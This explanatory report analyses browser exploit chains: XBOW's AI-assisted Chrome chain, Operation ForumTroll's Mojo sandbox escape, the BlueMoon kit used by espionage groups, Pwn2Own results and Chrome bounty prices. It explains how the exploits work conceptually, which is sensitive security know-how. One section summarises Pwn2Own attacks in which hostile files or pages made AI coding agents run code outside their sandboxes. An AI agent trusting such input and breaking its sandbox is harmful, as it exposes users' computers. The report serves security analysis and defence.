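Another team's work suggests that six days is not yet normal. The security firm Calif built a chain of five Chrome bugs, from V8 to the GPU process, mostly using AI tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026), the work took three months, part-time, from discovery to a finished exploit. Calif collected $117,000 in rewards. The two chains had different targets and numbers of bugs, so the comparison is rough, but Calif's pace is closer to XBOW's first attempt than to its second.

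### What people outside XBOW have confirmed

According to The Hacker News, Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with the V8 and Crashpad bugs and list the versions that fixed them. The site also reports that Google confirmed all three bugs and paid the reward. The WebP bug is harder to trace because XBOW's announcement gives it the number CVE-2026-85045, which Google and Dolan-Gavitt's own write-up use for the V8 bug. Other coverage repeats the announcement's numbering, including *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* (Antipov, 2026), a news article for a Russian security site.

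XBOW describes the award as the first for a full chain under reward rules that Google introduced in April 2026. Google had paid the same amount for a single sandbox escape the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* (2025).

Some of XBOW's wider claims go beyond the evidence. In its press release, carried by Taiwan's 中央社 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), chief executive Oege de Moor says that even less severe vulnerabilities can now be combined into a dangerous attack. That may be true in general, but this chain doesn't demonstrate it, because the V8 and Crashpad bugs are both rated high severity. He also says that attackers are already working at this speed. The chain shows that a skilled team could, but XBOW's own work is not evidence of what attackers are doing.

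The press release also estimates that the bugs affected about a billion people, roughly everyone who uses Chrome on Windows. Antipov points out that this counts people who could have been exposed before the fixes, not computers that anyone broke into, and XBOW says nobody used the bugs against Chrome's users. The estimate also depends on all three bugs having been in the stable version of early August. XBOW demonstrated its chain on the Beta, and the first stable release of Chrome 152 already contained the Crashpad fix.

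Antipov's headline says that XBOW's AI put the chain together by itself, but his article concludes that the work does not prove this. Dolan-Gavitt's account supports the article. The agents did most of the searching and building, but people made the decisions that determined whether the parts would fit together.

### What the chain cost, layer by layer

Chrome's two sandboxes made the attack harder. To get past them, XBOW needed two more bugs in unrelated code and had to join the stages together. Without the sandboxes, something like the V8 bug might have been enough for the whole attack.

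However, each stage added to the total cost rather than multiplying it. To illustrate, if the $40,000 had been split equally among the V8 stage, the WebP stage, the Crashpad stage and the work of joining them, each would have cost $10,000, and Chrome's two sandboxes would have raised the cost of the attack from $10,000 to $40,000. Another barrier of similar difficulty would have added $10,000, a 25% increase. If one bug stopped working, XBOW could have replaced that stage for about $10,000, or less if it had a spare. The actual split was surely less even, and a barrier much harder to break than the others would add much more.

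The campaigns ran in parallel, so the six days reflect the slowest campaign plus the time taken to join their results, not the sum of all five. Another barrier would have required another campaign, and so more money, but it might not have added a day. Extra layers may therefore not slow down an attacker who can work on them at the same time.

The additive rule also means that cheaper tools lower the cost of the whole chain. If AI agents cut the cost of every stage, and of joining the stages, to a tenth, the whole chain costs a tenth as much, whether it has three stages or ten. Each extra layer still adds to the attacker's cost, but by less than before. Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix bugs first.

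The short life of a chain is a better argument for layers. XBOW finished its chain on August 7 and the Crashpad fix arrived on August 25, so the chain would have worked against fully updated copies of Chrome for at most about eighteen days. A spy would not have reported the bugs, as XBOW did, but a spy's chain would have been exposed to the same stream of fixes. Google (2026) counted 327 security fixes in the August 25 release alone, and a fix to any one of the chain's bugs would have broken it.

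Attackers can respond by keeping replacement bugs ready, and for V8 at least there seem to have been some. On August 4, in the middle of XBOW's six days, a researcher named Salvatore Gulizia reported a different V8 bug to Google. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) reports that Google fixed it on September 3, in the same update as XBOW's V8 bug, and that by then someone was already using an exploit for it in real attacks. Gulizia's bug only let an attacker run code inside the sandbox, so they would still have needed a way out. But for at least a month, Chrome had two V8 bugs that could each have supplied a chain's first stage.

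## Chains used by spies: Operation ForumTroll and the BlueMoon kit

Spies keep their exploit chains secret and use them against chosen people, whereas XBOW built its chain for a reward and gave the bugs to Google. Security researchers have analysed two recent examples. An espionage group used one against Russian organisations in March 2025, in Operation ForumTroll. At least four groups used the other, the BlueMoon kit, within days of each other in August and September 2026.

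### The ForumTroll emails

In mid-March 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections that all began with an emailed invitation to the Primakov Readings, a scientific and expert forum. Each email contained a link, and opening it in Chrome was enough to install spyware. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll*, the targets were media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia.

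The attackers tried to keep their exploits from being discovered. Each link was unique to one recipient and worked only briefly. Kaspersky explained that October in *Mem3nt0 mori* that the page first ran a small script to check the visitor's browser, probably to screen out mail servers that open links automatically. If the visitor passed, the attackers' server sent a key to decrypt the next stage, which was hidden in what looked like ordinary font and script files.

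That stage should have been the exploit that takes over the renderer process, but Kaspersky never obtained it. By the time its researchers examined the site, it only redirected visitors to the real forum. Capturing the exploit would have meant waiting for another wave of attacks and leaving users at risk of infection. The researchers did capture the sandbox escape.

### A number that meant something else to the browser process

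The escape used CVE-2025-2783, a logic bug in the code behind Mojo, the system Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. It was a zero-day, meaning attackers exploited it before users could get a fix.

On Windows, a program refers to a file, a process or a thread (a sequence of instructions that a process is running) by a number called a handle. Renderers have too few permissions to pass handles directly to other processes, so the browser process copies them across on request. Windows also has pseudo-handles, fixed numbers that mean "the current process" or "the current thread", so what they refer to depends on which program uses them.

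The exploit sent the browser process the number that means "the current thread" and asked it to send that back to the renderer. When the browser process copied the handle to return it, the number referred to one of its own threads, so the renderer received a real handle to a thread inside the browser process. The attackers used that handle to make the thread run their code.

Chrome's code already checked for the number that means "the current process", but not for the one that means "the current thread". This mistake doesn't corrupt memory, so a defence like MiraclePtr could not have stopped it. An attacker who controlled a renderer on Windows could use it to reach the browser process, and from there the user's files. The ForumTroll attackers installed spyware that logged keystrokes, searched for documents to steal and ran commands the attackers sent.

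Kaspersky traced the error to the point where Chrome's sandbox meets Windows. Soon after Google's fix, Firefox's developers found and fixed a similar pattern in their own message code, so one old Windows shortcut had weakened the sandboxes of two browsers. Later that year, Google paid $250,000 to the finder of a similar Mojo bug, CVE-2025-4609.

### What one patch did

The ForumTroll escape was self-contained. It carried its own copy of the Mojo libraries, which the attackers had built from Google's public source code, so it could exchange messages with the browser process without help from the renderer exploit. The attackers' script could start it with a single call. They could probably have paired it with any exploit that ran native code in a renderer, just as XBOW could replace one stage of its chain and keep the rest.

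Google released its fix on March 25, less than two weeks after Kaspersky noticed the attacks. Kaspersky wrote that the patch effectively blocked the entire chain, although its researchers never learned what the first bug was.

However, the attackers lost only part of the chain. If nobody else found the renderer bug, they could have reused their exploit for it with a new sandbox escape. ForumTroll's precautions seem to have kept Kaspersky from recovering more than one of the two bugs, but they also limited the attack to victims who clicked a short-lived personal link.

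Kaspersky's reports list the kinds of organisation that received the emails but don't give the number of victims. The chain worked for at least the ten days or so between detection and patch, and possibly longer, because the attackers may have used it before anyone noticed.

### BlueMoon's three bugs

The second chain began with the V8 flaw that Salvatore Gulizia had reported to Google on August 4, 2026, for a reward of $1,000. By the end of the month, spies were using it as the first stage of an exploit kit, a ready-made package of exploits that an attacker can put on their own web page. The email security company Proofpoint discovered the kit, named it BlueMoon, and published the original analysis, *Once in a BlueMoon*, on September 9.

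| Stage | Vulnerability | What the attacker gained | When a fix reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8's compilers | CVE-2026-85046 | Control of the region that holds most JavaScript objects | September 3 |
| V8 sandbox | CVE-2026-87491 | Native code in the renderer process | September 8 |
| Windows kernel | CVE-2026-85880 | Enough privilege to take over the browser process | September 8 |

The fix dates for Chrome come from IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026).

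The first bug resembles the one XBOW found in Maglev. When a script sorts a list, V8's compilers choose a fast routine suited to the kind of items in it, and a hostile script could change the kind of items during the sort. The second bug let the attacker alter V8's records about WebAssembly, a compact form of code that web pages can supply, so that the renderer ran the attacker's instructions.

BlueMoon then attacked the Windows kernel instead of exploiting a flaw in Mojo or the browser process. Its kernel exploit gave the renderer a privilege that Windows normally reserves for programs that inspect other programs. The renderer used this privilege to open the browser process and make that process download and start a program of the attacker's choice.

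This last exploit worked only on older versions of Windows: several releases of Windows 10, the first release of Windows 11, and two server editions. The kit checked the version before running the exploit. On a newer machine, the attackers could take over the renderer but could not escape it.

### Who used the kit

The first group Proofpoint saw using BlueMoon was TA412, also known as APT31, which US prosecutors have tied to China's Ministry of State Security. From August 28 it emailed a few American charities and advocacy groups, mining companies and commodity traders, sometimes posing as students looking for internships. Its malware installed a browser extension, disguised as Google's Gemini assistant, that recorded keystrokes and stole cookies.

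On September 2, a second group, aligned with China, began sending fake business inquiries to American aerospace companies, and a third, which Proofpoint has not linked to any country, attacked a Vietnamese manufacturer. A day later, a fourth group, probably aligned with China, began targeting government, consulting and financial organisations in Indonesia and Singapore.

Volexity, a security firm independently investigating the same exploits, found another Chinese group using them on September 3 and 4, with fake copies of real websites. According to Volexity's *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (2026), two of the kit's three embedded components were identical to ones the firm had already analysed, and the main change was in the third, which fetched the group's own malware.

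The groups' exploit code came from a common source. Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly told The Record that the code was practically identical, down to the variable names and the programmer's comments (*Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*).

### A race against a fix that was already public

Google's developers added the fix for Gulizia's bug to Chromium's public source code on August 7, but it did not reach ordinary Chrome users until September 3. During this delay, which security researchers call a patch gap, anyone can read the changed code, work out the bug and attack people who do not yet have the fix. Proofpoint thinks BlueMoon's developer probably did this for both V8 bugs.

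Google tries to keep details of bugs from attackers. It says in its notice for the September 8 release, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), that it may restrict access to bug reports until most users have updated. But in an open-source project the change to the code is public, and it gives attackers a clue about the bug.

If the developer did start from the public fix, they had a working kit within 21 days, because TA412 was using it by August 28. Google's update reached the stable version of Chrome six days later. The groups' activity peaked on September 2 and 3, immediately before the patch, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days*.

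Proofpoint described the deployments as rushed for several reasons. The groups set up their web addresses and servers on the day of each campaign or in the few days before. The kit combined bugs in the newest Chrome with a kernel bug found only in older Windows, which ruled out many potential victims. By default, it also used a common command-line tool to save a program to a temporary folder and run it, which gave security software several chances to detect the attack. The code still contained the developer's debugging notes.

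Some of those notes suggest that the developer had help from AI, though Proofpoint found no conclusive proof. These notes record failed attempts and the reasons for later changes, and one refers to a "handover" document of the kind AI agents use to carry work from one session to the next.

The kernel exploit's file had a 2025 compilation date that did not appear to be forged, so Proofpoint thinks the developer attached the two V8 stages to an exploit they already had. If the date is right, the kernel exploit had worked for at least eight months before Microsoft fixed the bug. The V8 stages lasted about a week or two after their first known use. A chain can therefore contain parts of very different ages, and an attacker can keep a long-lived exploit in reserve until they have a short-lived one to combine it with.

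Kelly told The Record that a four-week gap used to be reasonable, because attackers rarely turned a fix into a working exploit that quickly. On September 8 Google began moving Chrome to a new release every two weeks, partly to shorten that gap. A two-week gap would have stopped a developer who needed the full 21 days, but not one who needed ten.

### When the owner stops protecting a chain

ForumTroll's operators hid their exploits, while BlueMoon's users spread theirs across several countries in a week, likely because BlueMoon's owner knew roughly when it would stop working. A secret bug may stay useful for months if nobody sees it in use, so each extra attack risks exposing it. Once a bug's fix is in the public source code, the bug will soon be of little use whatever its owner does, so the owner loses almost nothing by sharing it.

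The groups that came later did not have to find a V8 bug, a sandbox bypass or a kernel bug. The kit could get them past all three layers for whatever the supplier charged, if it charged anything. They still had to write convincing emails, register domains and supply malware. The additive rule therefore describes only what the kit's developer spent.

The cost of building BlueMoon is not publicly known. If it had been $40,000, which is XBOW's estimate for its own chain, and four groups had split it equally, each would have paid $10,000.

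It is also unclear how the groups got the kit. Proofpoint suggests they may share a commercial supplier, or a central state body may distribute tools to them. *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Volexity's researchers, who think the kit's adoption suggests a coordinated effort in which several groups customised a shared core.

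Commercial suppliers of this kind exist. Google's *New details on commercial spyware vendor Variston* describes a web framework that Google's researchers had found years earlier, which delivered an exploit for Chrome's renderer and then a sandbox escape. Kaspersky traced ForumTroll's malware back to 2022 and found other attacks in which it launched Dante, spyware from the Italian company Memento Labs, formerly Hacking Team. Dante shared code with ForumTroll's sandbox escape, so Kaspersky concluded that the campaign used the same toolset. The shared code is good evidence that the escape came from a commercial supplier, but it does not show that the supplier sold the escape to anyone else.

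Other chains have had more than one user. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected government hackers have used one chain against iPhones in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. The suspected attackers, a Russian state-backed group, used the same exploits as the spyware vendors Intellexa and NSO, including a Chrome chain against Android phones. Patches for all of these bugs already existed.

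A patch stops a chain only for people who install it. Proofpoint was still seeing BlueMoon on September 8, five days after Google fixed the flaw used in its first stage. Users of other browsers built on Chromium, such as Microsoft Edge, also had to wait for separate updates.

Kelly told CyberScoop that Proofpoint had directly observed fewer than 20 targeted organisations, but that the true number affected was probably much higher. A targeted organisation could be infected only if someone there clicked the link on a computer with an old enough version of Windows and without the Chrome update. Proofpoint expected criminals as well as spies to adopt the kit, and by then their targets would mostly have been people who were slow to update.

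### What "inside the sandbox" means in a bulletin

Help Net Security reported that BlueMoon's first bug was officially described as letting a remote attacker run code "inside the sandbox". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google security advisory (AV26-883)* (2026), issued the day after the fix, repeated Google's confirmation that an exploit existed and did not mention a chain. Someone who read only these notices might have thought the damage stopped at the renderer. Six days after the fix, Proofpoint and Volexity showed that attackers had been using two more bugs to escape the sandbox.

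The wording accurately describes what an attacker can do with the bug alone. It leaves out whether the attackers had a sandbox escape, who they were and how many people they reached. But installing spyware requires an escape, so when spies use a renderer exploit, defenders should suspect that they have an escape too.

In June 2026 Google fixed another exploited V8 bug, CVE-2026-11645, which also gave code execution inside the sandbox. An anonymous researcher had reported it about six weeks earlier and received $55,000. Daily Security Review's headline, *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access*, presents it as part of a chain that reaches the operating system. That is plausible, but the bug alone does not establish it. For BlueMoon, researchers had recovered the other stages of the chain.

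The same problem affects yearly counts of zero-days. GajShield's *CVE-2026-85046 Google patches sixth Chrome zero day exploited in attacks this year*, a security vendor's summary, lists the September bug as the sixth exploited Chrome vulnerability Google had fixed in 2026. The other five included the June bug, a second V8 flaw and two in graphics code. BlueMoon's sandbox bypass made at least seven when Google fixed it on September 8. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its figures for 2025 cover only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed. Such lists also count bugs rather than attacks. BlueMoon accounts for two of the seven Chrome bugs, plus one in Windows. ForumTroll needed at least two bugs but added only one to Chrome's list for 2025, because nobody identified its first exploit.

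## Pwn2Own: contest prizes and failed attempts against browsers

Researchers who study spies' exploits mostly see the attacks that worked, because an attack that fails at the sandbox often leaves no evidence. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in 2007, also records failures. Contestants register for a target in advance and attack it live, and the organiser publishes every result.

The Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own. It is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to software makers.

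### How the contest works

Under the Zero Day Initiative's 2026 rules, each target is fully patched and in its default configuration. Contestants must use vulnerabilities that nobody has published or reported to the maker. A browser exploit must work without any user action beyond opening a page. Each contestant gets three tries of up to ten minutes each within half an hour, and can give up a try to spend the time on repairs.

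A winner immediately hands over the exploit, with a written explanation of every bug it uses and in what order. The browser's maker then has 90 days to release a fix before the organiser publishes the details. Outsiders can therefore trust the organiser's count of the bugs in a winning entry more than a hacker's own account.

The organiser posts the prizes months ahead. A random draw decides who goes first, and only the first success against a target earns the full amount. Childs (2026) explains in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that later successes earn less. Entries that use a bug the target's maker already knew about also earn less.

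Browsers have several prizes each, depending on how far the exploit gets. A renderer-only entry takes over the renderer process and stops there. The larger prizes require the contestant to get out of it as well, through either a flaw in the browser or a flaw in the operating system's kernel. These were the prizes for 2026:

| Browser | Renderer only | Renderer plus kernel exploit | Renderer plus sandbox escape in the browser |
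|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | $75,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | $75,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| Apple Safari | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 |
| Mozilla Firefox | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The kernel route earns less than the browser route on Windows, and more on a Mac. The organiser gives no reason for the difference.

In 2025, the three tiers paid up to $60,000, $100,000 and $150,000, according to Childs (2025) in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*. Childs described the 2026 increase as "across the board", but the prize for a renderer-only Firefox exploit stayed at $50,000.

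### Firefox in 2025

Only two teams attacked a browser in Berlin in May 2025, and both chose Firefox. Edouard Bochin and Tao Yan of the security company Palo Alto Networks exploited a bug that let them write outside a block of memory (Childs 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). The next day, Manfred Paul exploited an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for its allotted space and the program continues with a wrong value (Childs 2025). Each entry earned $50,000.

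Mozilla stressed in *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) that neither attack had broken out of the sandbox. It said it had "verbal confirmation" that recent changes to the sandbox's design were the reason, but did not say who had confirmed it. Mozilla released fixed versions the same day, 11 hours after Paul's demonstration, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025).

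Attackers at the contest broke Firefox's first layer twice, and each time ended up in a process that could not take over the computer. But nobody attacked the sandbox on stage. The schedule that Childs (2025) published in *Pwn2Own Berlin* the day before the contest listed both entries as renderer-only.

The evidence that Firefox's sandbox would have held is that two strong teams entered without an escape, even though one would have doubled each prize, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Paul's case is more persuasive because he had exploited all four browsers at the 2024 contest. In February 2025 Childs wrote that Firefox "still" required a full exploit, which implies that Paul had needed a sandbox escape the year before. He showed none in 2025, by which time the organiser had accepted renderer-only entries.

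Mozilla's explanation fits those facts, but so do others. A contestant might have had a sandbox escape but kept it for a buyer who paid more, or a fix might have broken it shortly before the contest.

### Six browser entries in 2026

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), the schedule for the May 2026 contest, lists 49 entries. Six were against browsers, none against Chrome. The results come from Childs's daily reports for the first and second days.

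| Target | Entrant | Prize tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Orange Tsai, DEVCORE | Sandbox escape | Worked, $175,000 |
| Firefox | Ben Koo, Team DDOS | Renderer only | Withdrew |
| Firefox | Yoseop Kim | Renderer only | Withdrew |
| Firefox | Nguyen Thanh Dat, Viettel Cyber Security | Renderer only | Ran out of time |
| Safari | Tao Yan and Edouard Bochin, Palo Alto Networks | Renderer only | Ran out of time |
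| Safari | Kiyong Kwak and Song Nuri | Renderer only | Withdrew |

Of the 43 entries against targets other than browsers, 35 worked on stage. Browsers did much better, but there were only six entries against them. The five unsuccessful ones all targeted the renderer alone, so they are not evidence of how well the sandboxes behind it would have held.

A contestant running out of time is weak evidence that a layer is strong. An exploit that works on one try in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), in which case the organiser will record a failure. An attacker who gets a hundred people to open a page carrying the same exploit can expect about twenty infections.

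The withdrawals are even harder to interpret, because Childs gives no reasons for them. A contestant who withdraws after the contest starts loses half the points the entry would have earned, so people presumably don't do it lightly. The maker may have fixed the bug first. Zero Day Initiative's *The May 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) says that makers typically patch as much as they can just before the event. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) mentions a Firefox zero-day that "knocked out competing entries", which may account for one or both of the Firefox withdrawals. If so, Firefox had a usable renderer bug until shortly before the contest.

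An exploit may also have been weaker than its owner hoped. At another Pwn2Own, contestants withdrew a $1 million entry against WhatsApp and then disclosed only low-risk bugs to Meta, according to a headline in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

### The four bugs in Edge

The only successful browser entry avoided the renderer's defences. Orange Tsai, of the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, chained four logic bugs, none of which corrupted memory, in Microsoft's Chromium-based Edge browser.

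*In Origin We Trust* (Tsai, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes how Tsai's team skipped the usual first stages and attacked the browser process directly. The team found about 20 logic bugs and combined them into three attacks, including the Edge chain.

An origin is, roughly, the website that content comes from, and a browser uses it to decide what the content may do. Some origins have more privileges than others. Tsai describes "island-hopping between privileged origins", which suggests that an attacker first gets a script treated as part of one trusted page, then uses that page's privileges to reach another.

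The Zero Day Initiative published advisories on three of the four bugs in June 2026:

- *Microsoft Edge Origin Validation Error Security Bypass Vulnerability* concerns a sign-in feature that did not properly check where web content came from, so a hostile page could reach functions meant to be off limits.
- *Microsoft Edge Navigation Handling Universal Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability* concerns the code that moves the browser from page to page, which let an attacker run a script as though it belonged to another website.
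- *Microsoft Edge Feedback Log File Handling Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution* concerns a file path that Edge used without checking it. Together with other bugs, this let an attacker run code with the user's privileges.

The sign-in bug scored only 4.3 out of 10 for severity. Trend Micro called none of the four bugs "individually catastrophic" and attributed the chain to small mistakes in features that browser makers had added to Chromium. The chain therefore probably wouldn't have worked on Chrome without changes.

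Tsai's attack did not have to break address randomisation, the V8 sandbox or the operating system's restrictions on renderers, because Edge's own privileged code did what he wanted. Those defences may all have been working perfectly. Tsai needed one more bug than XBOW did against Chrome, but that does not mean his chain was harder to build, since the extra bug did not correspond to an extra barrier of the same kind.

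Microsoft could break the chain by fixing any one of its four bugs, assuming Tsai had no substitute among the other bugs he had found. DEVCORE's *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026) says that Microsoft released a patch within 24 hours of disclosure and that Tsai's team found the Edge chain by hand, without AI. Trend Micro reports that most of the year's contestants used AI agents.

### One bug against Codex

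On the same day, a team from Compass Security earned $40,000 for using a single bug to break into OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent that reads, writes and runs code on a user's computer. Childs classes the flaw as CWE-150, the standard label for a program that fails to neutralise special characters in its input, so that another part of the program treats them as instructions.

Contestants had to start from something a coding agent commonly handles, such as a web page or a code repository, and end by running code outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. The organiser left those protections on at their default settings. One mistake was enough to get past whatever layers Codex had between a hostile file and the user's machine.

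Other entries in the category did nearly as well. Contestants made eleven attempts against Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude, and ten worked on stage. Five of the ten, including all four against Claude, used at least one bug that the maker or another contestant had already found, according to the results for the three days, the last of them from Childs. That several people found the same flaws suggests they were not hard to find.

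According to Trend Micro, every AI product that was successfully attacked had trusted input from an outside tool or protocol without checking it. Browser designers have assumed since at least 2008 that web page content may be hostile, but misplaced trust was also the problem in Edge. Each mistake in Edge seems to have gained the attacker only a small step, whereas one mistake in Codex was enough for the whole attack.

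The comparison favours browsers for reasons other than their layers of defence. Coding agents were a new category, and browsers have had many years of contests to expose their easier bugs. The rules for coding agents also allowed the user to interact with the product several times during an attack.

None of these results measures the effectiveness of trained AI filters against attacks. Contestants could not win by getting a model to produce forbidden text unless the result also crossed a security boundary. The flaws Trend Micro describes were in the software connecting the model to the computer.

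### What the bug count adds to the prize

The number of bugs in a winning entry is an upper limit on how many an attacker needed to break the product by that route, and fixing any one of them might stop the attack. Contestants have good reason not to use more bugs than they need, because each extra one takes work to find and might be patched before the contest. The count is therefore probably close to the fewest they could manage, though someone else might need fewer.

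Prizes don't follow the count, as some winning entries from the two Berlin contests show.

| Target | Year | Bugs | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines on servers | 2025 | 1 | $150,000 |
| NVIDIA Triton, server software for AI models | 2025 | 4 | $30,000 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2026 | 1 | $40,000 |
| LM Studio, which runs AI models on a personal computer | 2026 | 5 | $40,000 |
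| Microsoft Edge | 2026 | 4 | $175,000 |

One bug in Codex earned as much as five in LM Studio, and one in ESXi earned five times as much as four in Triton. The ESXi bug was presumably very hard to find and use, since nobody had exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own before. Counting bugs doesn't measure that difficulty, and a system with one very strong barrier may be harder to attack than one with four weak barriers.

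A prize isn't a reliable measure of an attacker's cost, because the organiser sets the amount before anyone has tried the attack. The organiser may offer more for a target because it is popular or important to businesses, or because a sponsor wants the attention. In 2026 Amazon Web Services co-sponsored the contest, which let the organiser offer more for Firecracker, Amazon's software for isolating programs, but nobody entered against it.

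The luck of the draw also affects the prize. All five entries that tried to raise an ordinary user's privileges on Windows 11 succeeded, but only the first earned the posted $30,000. The next two earned $15,000 each and the last two $7,500 each because they had later slots, although the organiser recorded no reused bugs among them.

Those five results matter for browsers because a kernel exploit can replace a sandbox escape. Five teams had previously unknown ways to take over fully patched Windows 11, while only one team brought a working browser exploit. But the Windows entries started from a normal user account, so some of those exploits would probably not have worked from inside a browser's sandbox. The posted prizes are consistent with this limitation, whether or not the organisers intended it, since a kernel exploit adds $50,000 to the prize for a Chrome renderer exploit but earns $30,000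 on its own.

### The people who did not enter

Nobody attacked Chrome in Berlin in 2025 or 2026. This may be because researchers had a better place to take a Chrome exploit, not because Chrome was too hard. Google paid $250,000 for a sandbox escape in 2025, while the top Pwn2Own prize for Chrome in 2026 was $175,000. Researchers who go to Google directly can also report the bugs as soon as they work, without the risk that one is fixed before the contest in May.

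Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 filled up, a first for the contest, and the Zero Day Initiative closed registration early. Some of the researchers it turned away published their exploits, including ones for Firefox, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that others took theirs to the vendors. The Zero Day Initiative limited its next contest to 80 registrations.

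Spyware companies and governments also acquire exploits, and they want bugs that the browser's maker doesn't know about. Pwn2Own gives every winning bug to the maker, so anyone selling to those buyers has to stay out of the contest. China has its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, which SecurityWeek says has returned "under increased secrecy".

At least one team could break Chrome that spring. XBOW had already built its first full chain by then, and submitted it to Google.

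## Google's price list for Chrome bugs

Google buys Chrome bugs year-round through its bug bounty, the Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program, and publishes the most it will pay for each kind. The list has separate prices for bugs in the renderer, the V8 sandbox and the browser process, but these are probably a poor measure of how hard each layer is to break. Google cut many of the prices sharply in April 2026 and raised them again in October, and an attacker's costs are unlikely to have moved the same way.

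### The prices up to 2024

The programme opened in 2010 with a base reward of $500, according to ITPro's *Google triples rewards for Chromium bug hunters*. Google raised its rewards as Chrome improved. In Chromium Blog's *Fewer bugs, mo’ money* (2014), it said one increase was to recognise the extra effort needed because bugs had become harder to find and exploit. In 2019 it tripled the maximum reward for a basic report.

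By August 2024 the reward depended on which process the bug affected and how much the researcher could prove. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* listed these maximum rewards for memory corruption:

| Process affected | Basic report | Good report showing corruption | Controlled write | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, such as the browser process | $25,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
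| Highly privileged, such as the GPU or network process | $10,000 | $15,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Renderer or another sandboxed process | $7,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

A bug in the browser process could earn its finder at most $25,000 for a crash, but up to ten times as much for a working exploit. For renderer bugs, most of the increase came earlier, with a controlled write, in which the attacker chooses the place in memory. This was presumably because an attacker who has one is most of the way to running code.

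The rewards in the first two rows were for attacks that started from a renderer the researcher had already taken over. If the attack started from a web page instead, Google added the matching renderer reward. A chain from a web page to the browser process could therefore earn up to $305,000 ($55,000 plus $250,000). An earlier bonus for full chains had expired, so Google paid nothing extra under the 2024 rules for joining the two stages.

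Google paid much less for attacks that needed the victim to do something. It paid $5,000 to $10,000 for a sandbox escape that worked only after one or two ordinary clicks.

### Two defences with very different prices

The same rules set a reward for getting past MiraclePtr, the defence against use-after-free bugs in privileged processes. In August 2024 Google raised it from $100,115 to $250,128, as SecurityWeek's *Google Now Offering Up to $250,000 for Chrome Vulnerabilities* reported. A researcher could collect this on top of the reward for the bug itself, so someone with a new use-after-free in the browser process, a working exploit and a new way around MiraclePtr could earn up to $500,128.

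From November 2024, Google offered $5,000 for a V8 sandbox bypass, or $20,000 if it allowed a controlled write outside the sandbox. It offered more than twelve times the higher amount for a bypass of MiraclePtr, another defence against memory corruption.

The likely reason is that a MiraclePtr bypass would do more damage than a V8 sandbox bypass. Since Chrome 128, Google has not treated bugs that MiraclePtr covers as security bugs, so a general bypass would be a common-cause failure that made many of them dangerous again at once. Google had not yet made the V8 sandbox a full security boundary, and bypasses of it were not scarce, so one more would have changed less.

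### The $250,000 Mojo bug

On April 22, 2025, a researcher who goes by Micky reported CVE-2025-4609, a flaw in Mojo, Chrome's message system. According to SecurityWeek, his exploit escaped the sandbox and ran a command on the computer in 70 to 80% of attempts. Google fixed what it called "a very complex logic bug" in mid-May and paid him $250,000, the maximum for a sandbox escape.

Google had fixed the Mojo flaw used in Operation ForumTroll only four weeks before Micky's report, and that fix may have drawn researchers to the same code. Both flaws were logic bugs, which MiraclePtr does not protect against. Micky's stopped being useful to attackers about three weeks after he reported it, while the ForumTroll attackers kept theirs secret. Nobody has published what the ForumTroll escape cost, so Google's $250,000 is the nearest known price for a similar one.

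Micky's success rate would have limited a real attack. If a renderer exploit that works 80% of the time came first, and the two stages failed independently, the whole chain would work 56 to 64% of the time. That might be enough for criminals who can try it on thousands of people, but a spy with one chance at one target would want a more reliable chain.

Other bugs earned far less that year. In September, SecurityWeek reported rewards of $30,000 for another Mojo flaw, CVE-2025-10201, and $43,000 for CVE-2025-10200, a use-after-free in a different component. Google rated the use-after-free critical, one level above Micky's bug, but paid about a sixth as much for it. The 2024 table suggests why, since most of the money went to people who submitted working exploits.

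### The cut of April 2026

In April 2026 Google reduced the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome to $500, the same as in 2010. It multiplies that amount according to how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the bug. Researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of what they were, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

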